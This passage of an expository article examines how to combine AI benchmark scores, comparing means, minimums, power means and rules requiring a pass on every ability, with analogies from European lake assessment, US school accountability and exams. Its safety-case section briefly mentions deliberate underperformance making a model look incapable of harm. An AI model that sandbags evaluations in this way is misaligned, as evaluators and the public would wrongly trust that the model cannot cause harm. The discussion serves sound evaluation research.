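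Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite earlier research that puts the average correlation between people's mental test scores at about 0.45 to 0.50. At 0.5, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten abilities. This follows from a short argument:

1. Draw eleven independent numbers from the same bell curve, and call one of them the baseline.
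2. Let a person's ten scores be the other ten numbers minus the baseline. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5, because the baseline supplies half the variance of each.
3. The median score on each ability is zero, so the person is above the median on all ten only if the baseline is the lowest of the eleven numbers.
4. Each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1/11.

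If the abilities were independent, the chance would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. At a correlation of 0.45 it would be about 1 in 13.

So even with abilities as closely related as people's are, matching the typical person on all ten abilities is unusual. Under the same model, a person whose ten abilities average out to the population mean would have a lowest ability that is, on average, 1.09 standard deviations below that mean, near the 14th percentile. An AI system with the same overall average and its lowest ability at the 14th percentile would be about as uneven as an ordinary person.

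### How closely AI scores go together

Ilić and Gignac applied the methods of human intelligence research to 591 language models, using results they downloaded in March 2024. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. A single general factor, an underlying dimension that affects every test, accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–50% in people.

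The tests had been sorted into four abilities: reasoning, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of particular subjects. Apart from the general factor, however, the data supported only one group, which combined reading with subject knowledge. Three tests of subject knowledge had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with each other, so treating them as three dimensions instead of one would add almost nothing.

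Some of the difference between models and people may come from the tests. The language model tests were long and had little of the random error that weakens correlations in human data. None of them tested spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce higher correlations. Most of the models were also small by current standards, with a median of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the study mainly describes models of that period.

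In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the pattern changed over time. He grouped models by release date and used their scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. For each period he calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of the k tests has correlation r, this component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For four tests, that is 25% when r is 0 and 92.5% when r is 0.9.

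The last column of the table gives the correlation formula's estimate of how far a model's lowest score would fall below its average, in standard deviations.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Expected gap for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 0.54 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.33 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.53 |
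| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 0.78 |

According to Krakauer, developers first took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, tool use and programming. If so, the gap between a model's average and its lowest score more than doubled after early 2024, and the minimum became more informative because it was harder to predict from the mean.

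There is very little evidence for the last step. Krakauer calls his results preliminary, and the 64% comes from four models on four tests, too few for him to check whether a second component was real. The fall from 92% to 80% has slightly better support, because he found a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, when he added a test of graduate-level science. But that comparison had only seven models in each period. Scores on several of the older tests were also close to the maximum by then, and correlations tend to weaken when scores are bunched together.

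Newer and larger samples still show strong correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It also used data from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not fully independent.

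Part of the correlation may reflect progress, because newer models are better at nearly everything. After Zhu adjusted each benchmark for release date, the strongest of three factors accounted for 59.6% of the variation shared between benchmarks, down from 74.5%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five tests, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models released around the same time therefore probably differ in more ways than the raw correlations suggest, though how many more is uncertain.

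None of these studies gives a correlation for the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*. Zhu's main analysis excluded the only benchmark that used images, and Ilić and Gignac used only text tests.

High correlations also don't reveal gaps that all systems share. Suppose every model scores around 90% in mathematics and 10% in vision, and the models that do slightly better in one do slightly better in the other. The correlation could be close to 1, yet every profile would be extremely uneven. The formula with √(1 − r) misses this because it measures each ability relative to the average system. It can show whether a system is unusually weak at something compared with other systems, but it would not show that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage.

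### Splitting and merging categories

An evaluator can also change the minimum by regrouping the same questions into different categories. If a category's score is the average of its parts, splitting it can lower the minimum but never raise it, because at least one part must score at or below the average. Merging two categories has the opposite effect.

Fourati converts every subskill score in *A Definition of AGI* to a percentage. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is the average of 100% each for deduction, planning and working out what others believe, 50% for induction, and 0% for adaptation. In the adaptation test, a system must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on whether each attempt was right. If reasoning were the only domain in the profile, splitting it into these five subskills would lower the minimum from 70% to 0%.

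The next table gives GPT-5's weakest subskill in each domain.

| Domain | Domain score | Lowest subskill | Score on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | Culture | 50 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | All equal | 100 |
| Mathematics | 100 | All equal | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 | Adaptation | 0 |
| Working memory | 40 | Auditory | 0 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | All equal | 0 |
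| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | Avoiding made-up facts | 0 |
| Visual processing | 40 | Reasoning and spatial scanning | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 60 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music | 0 |
| Speed | 30 | Seven of the ten subskills | 0 |
| **Average** | **57** | | **25** |

The lowest subskill scores in each domain average 25%, less than half the overall score. GPT-4 scores zero on at least one subskill in every domain, so its average is 0%. This measure reflects some of the improvement between the two models, which the plain minimum does not.

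Fourati concludes that averaging within domains hides serious weaknesses and makes the domain scores too generous. That is true of GPT-5's reasoning score, which hides a zero. But subskill scores are coarser than domain scores. Adaptation is worth a single whole point, so a system scores either 0% or 100% on it, and 12 of GPT-5's 18 zeros are on single-point subskills like this one.

Splitting categories also affects the mean if the evaluator weights all the parts equally. GPT-5's 47 subskill scores average about 54%, slightly below its overall score of 57%, mainly because speed has ten subskills and most other domains have four or five. The minimum is much more sensitive to splitting. GPT-5's minimum would be 57% if the whole test counted as one category, but it is 0% with ten domains. If every question were its own category, a single mistake would reduce any system's or person's minimum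 to zero.

Merging dimensions can change the minimum just as much. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined memory storage and retrieval into one domain, weighted equally, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for memory. This would have been its minimum, since its next-lowest score is 30%, for speed. GPT-4's minimum would still have been zero because of its other gaps. The two models therefore tie at zero because storage and retrieval are scored separately.

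There is a good case for separating recall of training data from the ability to store new information, since a model can have the first without the second. But that case has to rest on an account of what the abilities are, because scores alone do not determine how many there should be. Zhu cites studies of language models that found one, three and eight factors, and attributes part of the disagreement to the rules researchers used to decide how many factors to keep.

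### A real list with two tests removed

Fourati also tabulates results on 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, which compared it with three other models in late 2025. These results show how much a minimum can depend on one or two tests. All four models had their lowest score on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1's minimum would be its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen.

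| Model | Minimum, all 17 benchmarks | Without MathArena Apex | Without ScreenSpot-Pro either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

GPT-5.1 ranks third on the full list, last when one test is removed and second when two are removed. Its mean is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's on both the full list and the shortest list. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on all three lists, so its lead does not depend on the two removed tests, although Google chose the original list.

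### Fixing the list in advance

Anyone who chooses the dimensions after seeing the scores can raise a system's minimum by dropping its worst test or merging that test with a better one. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the list of dimensions before testing, along with the weight of each part and a rule for splitting or merging categories.

The level of detail in the list of dimensions should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Reynolds argues that a report must keep the detail required to support later claims, because an average can make cases that differ in important ways look identical. A company hiring out an AI assistant to answer phones needs a separate score for speech recognition, but probably not for musical judgement. A claim about general intelligence requires a list based on a theory of intelligence, with reasons for any departures from it.

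Correlations can help identify duplicate tests, such as the three knowledge tests in Ilić and Gignac's data. Merging them would reduce noise, and a weakness in knowledge could then set the minimum through only one score instead of three. But a correlation describes the systems that researchers have already tested, and it can change when they test others. After Krakauer removed the effect of the first component, competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.92 in one period and 0.13 in the next. Each period had only seven models, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but an evaluator who had merged the two tests could not have detected it.

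Zhu's study illustrates the benefit and the limits of fixing the list of benchmarks in advance. He decided beforehand to keep a benchmark only if at least 60 model configurations had a score on it, and he checked this by counting the scores, without using their values. Thirteen of fourteen candidates passed. He then moved the image benchmark to a secondary analysis, because requiring it would have cut his sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. A minimum over the remaining 12 benchmarks could not have revealed a weakness in vision. Selecting benchmarks by the number of scores protects against choosing them for their results, but it favours abilities that people already test often.

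Lists also have to change as old tests become too easy. Evaluators can then run some systems on both versions. If a system's minimum is 45% on the old list and 38% on the new one, the 7-point drop comes from the list or from noise, because the system is the same. Without such an overlap, evaluators should compare systems tested on different lists only by their minimums over the dimensions the lists share. This comparison is fair but narrower, and it may leave out the ability that set one system's minimum.

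If the lists have too few abilities in common, an evaluator can compare each minimum with the value expected for a list of that length. Suppose one system has a mean of 60% and a minimum of 45% on five abilities, and a second has a mean of 60% and a minimum of 40% on twenty. If measured scores in both suites typically spread by 11.1 points around a system's mean, the expected minimums are 47% for the first system and 39% for the second. The second system is then slightly more even than expected, despite its lower minimum, and the first is slightly less even than expected.

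This method needs an estimate of the typical spread, preferably from many systems. Using the spread of a single profile is riskier, because a very low score increases that spread and therefore looks less unusual. GPT-5's ten domain scores have a standard deviation of 33 points, and its zero for memory storage is 57 points below its mean, or 1.7 standard deviations. The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve, measured the same way, would be about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean on average. By this standard, the zero is ordinary for such an uneven profile, which also has scores of 30% and 40% and several at or near 100%.

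## Rules that require a pass on every dimension

Evaluators often need a decision more than a score. A buyer may want to know whether an AI system is good enough at every ability on a list, and a regulator may want to know whether every part of a lake's wildlife is healthy. A conjunctive rule gives a pass only if each dimension clears its own pass mark. If all the marks are the same, the evaluator only has to check whether the minimum score clears that mark. Otherwise, the evaluator checks each dimension against its own mark, as Reynolds's imaginary law firm did.

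### The intersection-union test

Measured scores depend partly on luck, so an evaluator may want strong evidence before certifying a system. In 1982, the statistician Roger Berger described a method for this called the intersection-union test. He applied it to acceptance sampling, in which a buyer tests a sample of goods on several properties and accepts the batch only if every property is good enough.

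Let μ₁, …, μₖ be a system's true scores and c₁, …, cₖ the pass marks. The evaluator starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. Here it is that the system falls short somewhere:

- Null hypothesis: μ₁ ≤ c₁ or μ₂ ≤ c₂ or … or μₖ ≤ cₖ
- Alternative: μ₁ > c₁ and μ₂ > c₂ and … and μₖ > cₖ

In set theory, "or" corresponds to a union and "and" to an intersection, hence the name. The evaluator tests each dimension at the 5% level, so that a system at or below the mark has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. The system passes overall only if it passes every test. The chance of a false overall pass is then also at most 5%:

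1. If the system does not deserve to pass, its true score on at least one dimension, j, is at or below the mark.
2. To pass overall, it has to pass the test on dimension j.
3. It does that at most 5% of the time, so it passes all the tests at most 5% of the time.

The argument does not require the tests to be independent. Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, because each adds a chance of a false result. Here a system must pass every test, so adding tests can only make it harder for an unqualified system to pass, and no correction is necessary. The tests do have to be sound, because the 5% guarantee no longer holds if the test of the weak ability is too easy.

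With 100 questions per dimension and a pass mark of 60%, a system must score about 68% on every dimension to pass at the 5% level. The chance of a false pass comes close to 5% only when one ability is at the pass mark and the others are far above it. If two abilities are at the mark and their tests are independent, the chance is at most 0.25%.

### The cost in missed passes

The power of a test is the chance that it passes a system that deserves to pass. If each of ten independent tests has 90% power, a deserving system passes all ten only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Each test needs about 99% power for the full set to have 90%.

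In the example with 100 questions and a mark of 60%, a system needs a true score of about 74% to have a 90% chance of passing one test, and about 78% on every ability to have a 90% chance of passing all ten. A system with a true score of 74% on every ability would have the same chance of passing all ten if the evaluator asked about 177 questions per ability instead of 100.

The problem is smaller when errors are correlated across tests. If the errors on the ten tests had a correlation of 0.5, the system with 90% power on each test would pass them all about 60% of the time. Perfect correlation would raise that to only 90%.

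Retakes also help capable systems pass, but they make false passes more likely. If a system may retake each failed test once, with new questions, its chance of passing each test rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of passing all ten rises from 35% to 90%. However, a system that is at the mark on one ability also gets two attempts at that test, so the limit on false passes rises from 5% to 9.75%. To keep the limit at 5%, the evaluator would have to run each attempt at about the 2.5% level. A developer who quietly reruns a failed test gets the benefit of a retake without this adjustment.

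### The European rule for lakes and rivers

Environmental regulators have used a worst-of rule for years. The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), known as the Water Framework Directive, requires countries to assess several groups of living things in rivers, called biological quality elements: aquatic plants and algae, bottom-dwelling invertebrates, and fish. Regulators rate each water body as high, good, moderate, poor or bad, and must restore any that is moderate or worse.

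The directive does not specify how to combine several biological elements. According to Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, the rule for doing so comes from European guidance of 2005, which recommended "one-out, all-out", where the element in the worst condition determines the biological status.

Unlike the intersection-union test, this rule doesn't set a limit on either kind of error. Suppose a lake is sound on five elements, and each assessment independently has a 10% chance of wrongly failing it. The lake then fails 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the time. A false failure may lead a government to pay for restoration that the lake does not need.

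### Ten Polish lakes

Moe and colleagues compared four rules on ten lakes in the catchment of the river Wel in central Poland, where farm runoff over-fertilises the water. They had 2009 data on five elements: floating algae, algae that grow on surfaces, larger water plants, invertebrates and fish. They tried these rules:

- the worst element decides
- the worst element decides, leaving out invertebrates
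- the average of the five classes, numbered from 1 for high to 5 for bad
- a weighted average, with 10% for invertebrates and 22.5% for each of the others

Invertebrates received less weight because their index was less certain. The table shows the results for four of the lakes, calculated from the published index values and class boundaries.

| | Kiełpińskie | Dąbrowa Mała | Hartowieckie | Zarybinek |
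|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating algae | High | Poor | Moderate | Poor |
| Algae on surfaces | Good | High | Good | Moderate |
| Larger plants | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Poor |
| Invertebrates | Moderate | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Fish | High | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Worst element** | Moderate | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| **Worst, without invertebrates** | Moderate | Poor | Moderate | Poor |
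| **Average** | Good | Moderate | Moderate | Poor |
| **Weighted average** | Good | Good | Moderate | Poor |

The worst-element rule rated all ten lakes moderate or below, so all of them needed restoration. Averaging raised nine of them by at least one class. Dąbrowa Mała could be rated poor, moderate or good from the same data, depending on the rule.

Noise probably doesn't explain the difference at Kiełpińskie. Its plants and invertebrates both scored at least one standard deviation below the boundary for good status. If their errors were independent, a new round of sampling centred on the same values would put both in the good class only about 1% of the time. Averaging there lets healthy fish and algae make up for plants and invertebrates in worse condition, rather than correcting a measurement error.

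To study noise, Moe and colleagues simulated 10,000 new samples for each element in each lake at three levels of uncertainty. They classified every sample and counted how often a lake's class differed from its original class under the same rule. The total number of errors did not differ significantly between the rules. However, the worst-element rule put lakes in too low a class significantly more often than the averages did, and the simple average put them in too high a class more often than the worst-element rule did.

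Higher uncertainty significantly increased errors under the two worst-element rules but had no significant effect under the averages. The evidence that it increased errors toward a lower class was weaker (p = 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

These results measure how stable each rule is, not how closely it matches a lake's real condition. Like the bootstrap, the simulation treats the original measurements as correct, so it can miss noise that had already lowered the worst element. Some of the uncertainties were also assumed, because there were too few fish and invertebrate samples to estimate them.

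*Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (Caroni, van de Bund and colleagues, 2013) used simulated and monitoring data and also found one-out, all-out to be the strictest rule. Moe and colleagues report that in the simulations for Swedish lakes, with two to four elements each, uncertainty also caused more errors under the worst-element rule than under averaging. Caroni and colleagues still considered the rule acceptable when the elements responded to different pressures and uncertainty was not high. Adding elements changed the results, and this was most problematic when all the elements responded to the same pressure. The three nearly identical knowledge tests in Ilić and Gignac's data would cause the same problem if a pass on each were required.

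### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, reports on a meeting of British specialists who were working out how to apply the European rule. It contains calculations and worked examples instead of a large simulation. He describes three ways to treat uncertainty:

- Fail-safe: the measured quality must be somewhat better than the standard.
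- Face value: the evaluator ignores sampling error.
- Benefit of the doubt: the measured quality may be somewhat worse than the standard.

The intersection-union test is a fail-safe method. The specialists generally favoured the benefit of the doubt, and most assessments of water bodies required 95% confidence before declaring a failure. The next table applies all three approaches to an AI system that takes ten independent tests of 100 questions each, with a pass mark of 60%. To pass, the system must score at least about 68% on each test under the fail-safe approach, 60% at face value and about 52% with the benefit of the doubt. The table treats measured scores as normally distributed.

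| True scores | Passes under fail-safe | Passes at face value | Passes with benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 80 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| All ten at 70 | 2% | 86% | 100% |
| All ten at 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 60% |
| Nine at 80, one at 50 | 0% | 2% | 35% |

A system with 70% accuracy on every dimension is 10 points above every pass mark, but it almost never passes under the fail-safe rule. It always passes under the benefit-of-the-doubt rule, but a system with a real gap also passes about a third of the time. More questions would reduce both errors.

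Giving the benefit of the doubt reverses the null hypothesis to "every element is satisfactory", so each extra test adds another chance of failing a satisfactory lake. Ellis considers a lake exactly on the boundary for every element, with a 5% risk of failing on each. Its risk of failing overall is 5.0% with one element, 9.8% with two and 22.6% with five.

An evaluator can hold the overall risk at 5% by requiring more confidence on each element. For m independent elements, the required confidence is 0.95^(1/m), which is 99.0% for five. But Tony Warn of the Environment Agency, the regulator for England and Wales, objected that somebody could then weaken the test on a bad element by adding many pristine ones. For example, if an index has a standard error of 0.05, an element tested alone fails when it is about 0.08 below the boundary, but an element tested as one of five must be about 0.12 below.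 Ellis sees considerable merit in choosing two or three elements carefully, testing each at 95%, and accepting an overall risk of 10 or 15% for a borderline lake.

The specialists also considered pooling the evidence by converting each confidence level into a position on the bell curve, adding the positions, and dividing by the square root of the number of elements. In one example, four elements give 51%, 85%, 92% and 90% confidence that a lake is moderate or better. One-out, all-out uses the lowest figure, 51%, while pooling gives 97%. For the lake Llyn Helyg, confidence in good status or better was 20% under one-out, all-out and 99.5% after pooling, although some of the inputs to this comparison were estimates.

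Pooling makes sense when several tests address the same question. Two mathematics tests can both be evidence of mathematical ability, but a good mathematics score is not direct evidence about vision. The specialists preferred one-out, all-out because they thought the elements would nearly always reflect at least partly different pressures. They also agreed that regulators should choose a rule before seeing the data, so that nobody could switch to pooling after a disappointing result.

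### The precautionary defence

The directive follows the precautionary principle. Moe and colleagues explain that damage to one part of an ecosystem indicates that something is wrong with the whole. Fish and algae may also respond to different kinds of damage, such as lost habitat and excess nutrients, or to damage on different scales, so an average could hide the one element that reveals a problem.

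The alternatives also have faults. Weights require a justification, and a government could choose weights that improve its result. Leaving out the most uncertain element, as the 2005 guidance allows, may remove the most vulnerable one. Monitoring programmes might then stop measuring it, and regulators would lose the data that could show whether leaving it out was a mistake.

Critics reply that the rule is unreasonably strict, especially when there are many elements. Moe and colleagues cite two large Estonian lakes, Võrtsjärv and Peipsi, which were classed as moderate although experts judged that they should be good. These cases suggest that the rule can rate lakes too low, but they don't prove it wrong, because expert judgement is subjective. Moe and colleagues do not recommend a single replacement, but they want future guidance to consider alternatives and explain how to weight the elements.

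The precautionary argument for requiring a pass on every element is strongest when failing to detect a damaged lake is much worse than restoring a healthy one. It doesn't justify noisy measurements, because better sampling would reduce unnecessary restoration while still protecting the most sensitive element.

### When a strict rule passes too much

The one-out, all-out rule also governs the chemical status of European waters. A water body is rated good only if every listed pollutant stays within its limits. The list has grown from 33 substances to 45. If a clean river had an independent 1% chance of a false excess on each of 45 substances, it would fail 36% of the time.

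Water bodies can also be wrongly rated good. Loga and Przeździecki (2021), in *Uncertainty of chemical status in surface waters*, examined Polish monitoring data from 2016 to 2018. They estimated that the chemical status could be wrong for about 25% of rivers and 30% of lakes rated good, compared with about 20% of those rated below good.

Many concentrations are too low for laboratories to measure reliably. European rules replace such readings with half the smallest concentration the laboratory can reliably quantify. If every reading is this low, the substituted values are all the same and their standard deviation is zero, which makes the status look certain. Loga and Przeździecki used the substituted values to calculate the average but zeros to calculate the spread. A standard error of zero is misleading here for the same reason it is on an AI test where a system fails every question.

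When laboratories had not measured every substance, the assessment used only those they had measured. A worst-of rule can't fail a river for a pollutant nobody measured, so a regulator who tests less may report cleaner water. A conjunctive rule for AI therefore needs a provision for missing required tests. Otherwise a developer could turn a likely failure into a pass by skipping the test.

### American schools and their subgroups

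The No Child Left Behind Act, which the US Congress passed in 2001, applied a similar rule to schools. States set yearly targets for the share of pupils who were proficient in reading and mathematics. The targets applied to the whole school and separately to groups within it, such as poor pupils, pupils with disabilities, pupils still learning English and those from each major racial or ethnic group. A school could miss its target because one group fell short in one subject. The rule was meant to stop a good average from hiding a group that the school was failing to teach.

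The economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger warned in 2002 that school test scores were too volatile for many of the ways states used them. The median American elementary school had only 69 pupils per grade. Small schools were more likely to have very high or very low results, and so to receive rewards or penalties, partly because luck affected their scores more. Kane and Staiger also pointed out that separate targets for racial groups put integrated schools at a disadvantage, because those schools had more groups that could fail.

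The size of this disadvantage is clear in an example where two schools each test 120 pupils, and every pupil has a 65% chance of reaching proficiency. To meet the target, at least 60% of the pupils in every group must be proficient. The first school has one group, so it needs at least 72 proficient pupils and misses the target about 11% of the time. The second has four groups of 30 and needs at least 18 proficient pupils in each, so it misses the target about 63% of the time, even though its pupils are just as good. Kane and Staiger warned that such rules could even give districts a reason to segregate pupils.

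States could set a minimum size below which a group did not count separately. This reduced false failures, but a small group could then do badly without consequences for the school. AI evaluators would face the same choice if they dropped abilities with too few test questions. Combining several years of results, or adding questions, would make the smaller groups' scores more precise without excluding them.

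Groups of children, unlike the abilities in an AI profile, have a claim to fair treatment, so a state can reject trade-offs between groups without a weak-link argument.

### Examinations with several parts

Examiners can use a conjunctive rule, a compensatory rule such as an average, or a combination that requires a certain average and a lower minimum on each part. The table compares three rules for an examination with four independent parts of 100 questions each, again treating measured scores as normally distributed.

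| Candidate's true scores | Every part at least 60 | Average at least 60 | Average at least 60 and every part at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66, 66, 66, 66 | 65% | 99% | 99% |
| 80, 80, 80, 55 | 16% | 100% | 84% |
| 90, 90, 90, 40 | 0% | 100% | 2% |

The first candidate is above 60% on every part but fails the conjunctive rule about a third of the time. The average is steadier, but it also passes the third candidate, who would be a poor choice for a job that depended on their weakest part.

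The combined rule handles both of these candidates well, though the second is harder to judge. The combined rule is too lenient if 55% is a serious deficiency, and the conjunctive rule is too strict if the 60% mark was arbitrary. Examiners can use statistics to find how often each rule passes a candidate, but they still have to decide what level of skill the job requires.

Many examinations require a pass on every part but allow some wrong answers within a part. A learner driver, for example, has to pass both a theory test and a practical test but can get some theory questions wrong. AI evaluators could likewise average the scores on questions within each ability and require a pass on every ability. A right answer could then make up for a wrong one only if both questions measure roughly the same thing.

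### Ruling out a dangerous ability

When a developer claims that a system is broad, a measured minimum that is too low is a cautious error, because it can make the system fail when it should pass but not pass when it should fail. When the developer claims that a system lacks an ability it would need to cause harm, the same error makes the system look safer than it is.

Developers may make this second claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes "inability" arguments, which hold that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways a model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent them, and uses the model's results to argue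 that it lacks the capability to cause that harm.

Suppose an attack requires five abilities, each with a true score of at least 50%. A system with a true score of 55% on all five can carry it out. But with 100 independent questions per ability, at least one measured score falls below 50% about 58% of the time. An evaluator who accepted any score below 50% as proof of a missing ability would call this system safe more often than not.

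Requiring a statistically significant shortfall would help, but the evaluator would still have five chances to find one. If all five abilities were exactly at 50% and each independent test had a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false shortfall would be 22.6%. The calculation is the same as for the borderline lake with five elements, except that a false failure here gives false reassurance. The evaluator should either require 99% confidence on each ability or name the missing ability in advance and test only that one.

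| | Claim of breadth | Claim of inability |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator must show | Every score is above its mark | At least one necessary score is below its mark |
| Effect of testing more abilities at the 5% level | No increase in the 5% limit on false passes | More chances of false reassurance |
| Cautious estimate of the minimum | Lower confidence limit | Upper confidence limit |

For the earlier system with ten equal abilities at 60%, those limits averaged about 44% and 65%. Someone certifying the system's breadth should use the 44% limit, while someone assessing its danger should use the 65% limit.

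A strict grader, an unsuitable harness or deliberate underperformance can also make a model appear unable to do something it can do. If a cyberattack test showed a gap between harnesses as large as GPT-6 Astra's on the ARC-AGI-3 games, an inability argument based on the lower score would not apply to anyone using the other harness.

A real weakness may also fail to prevent harm, because an attacker can do that step personally or use another tool. There may be several routes to the same harm as well, each requiring different abilities. The limit on one route is the lowest score among the abilities it needs, and the danger depends on the route with the highest limit:

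danger = the maximum over routes of (the minimum over the abilities each route needs)

Suppose a system scores 80% in programming, 20% in persuasion and 70% in finding software flaws. An attack route that needs programming and persuasion is limited to 20%, but one that needs programming and finding flaws is limited to 70%. Reporting only the overall minimum of 20% would hide the more dangerous route. Anyone making an inability argument has to identify a missing ability on every route and show that the attacker cannot supply it some other way.

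## Single numbers that soften the minimum

An examiner who requires a certain average mark overall and a lower minimum mark on each part compromises between the mean and the minimum. Researchers have also built such compromises into single scores, in which a weak ability lowers the result sharply but does not decide it alone.

### What the arithmetic mean gains and hides

The mean gets steadier as the list of abilities grows, because each added test brings more questions. With a true score of 60% on every ability and 100 questions per test, its standard error is 1.5 points for ten abilities and 0.8 for forty. Spreading the same 1,000 questions over forty abilities instead of ten leaves the standard error at about 1.5.

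A longer list of abilities also makes a total failure on one of them harder to see in the mean. A zero on one ability lowers a system's mean by at most 10 points if there are ten abilities, 2.5 points if there are forty and 1 point if there are a hundred. Suppose one system scores 60% on all forty abilities, and another scores 60% on thirty-nine and zero on the last. Their means differ by 1.5 points, and noise alone would often produce a gap of that size between two identical systems.

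### Power means

A power mean raises every score to a power p, averages the results and then reverses the power:

Mₚ = ((s₁^p + … + sₖ^p)/k)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the kth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is k divided by the sum of 1/s₁, 1/s₂ and so on.

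The table applies the formula to the earlier example of System A, which scored 90 in mathematics, 80 in reading and 10 in visual processing. The last column compares the effects of the same very small gain in visual processing and in mathematics.

| Summary | p | System A | Effect of a gain in vision, relative to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 60.0 | Equal |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 41.6 | 9 times as large |
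| Harmonic mean | −1 | 24.3 | 81 times as large |
| Minimum | Limit as p falls | 10.0 | Only vision counts |

The ratio in the last column is (90/10)^(1 − p), so lowering p by 1 multiplies it by nine. The power mean is 12.5 at p = −5 and 11.2 at p = −10. For negative p, the power mean can never exceed the lowest score multiplied by k^(1/|p|), and this multiplier shrinks toward 1 as p falls, so the power mean approaches the minimum.

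With equal weights, this is the same formula that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links in the economy, with p = (σ − 1)/σ. Choosing p therefore means deciding how well one ability can replace another. Their σ of 0.3 corresponds to a p of about −2.3, which is stricter than the harmonic mean. When p is above zero, σ is above 1 and a weak ability does not cap the score.

The best-known use of a power mean is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines measures of health, education and income. In 2010 the index changed from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health.

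### Fourati's integrated score

Fourati rejects the pure minimum because it ignores progress outside the weakest ability, and he finds the harmonic mean nearly as unresponsive. He also thinks the arithmetic mean is too generous, since it can exceed 50% when several domains are below 50% and one is near zero. He calls the geometric mean a "sweet spot", but instead of settling on it he averages the power means over a range of p:

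integrated score = ½ × ∫ Mₚ dp, with p running from −1 to 1

The integrated score is the area under the graph of Mₚ against p, divided by the width of the range, 2, to give an average. A system with the same score on every ability has a flat graph, so its integrated score equals that common score. An uneven system's graph falls as p decreases, and its integrated score is lower than its mean.

Fourati applied the formula to the ten domain scores from *A Definition of AGI*, using Hendrycks and colleagues' earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

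| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Integrated score | 7% | 24% |

The minimum is zero for both models, but the integrated score more than triples, so it reflects progress outside the weakest domain, as Fourati wanted. It also penalizes a gap much more than the mean does. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage. With full marks in the other nine domains, it would get an integrated score of about 38%, the same as a system that scored 38% in every domain.

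But almost all of the 24% comes from values of p above zero. GPT-5's power means average about 46% for p between 0 and 1, and about 1% for p between −1 and 0. This is awkward for Fourati's argument that every essential faculty must reach a sufficient level. That requirement fits a p of zero or below, whereas a p above zero lets strengths make up for a weakness without limit. The score also depends on the range chosen for p. If it ran from −2 to 1, GPT-5's integrated score would be about 16%.

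### What replaces a zero

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined, since computing it would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero (one for GPT-5, four for GPT-4) with one millionth. He describes this constant as a minimal level of competence or as the measurement's noise floor, the smallest ability a test could detect.

The choice of constant largely determines GPT-5's geometric mean. Written as fractions, the nine domain scores above zero have the product

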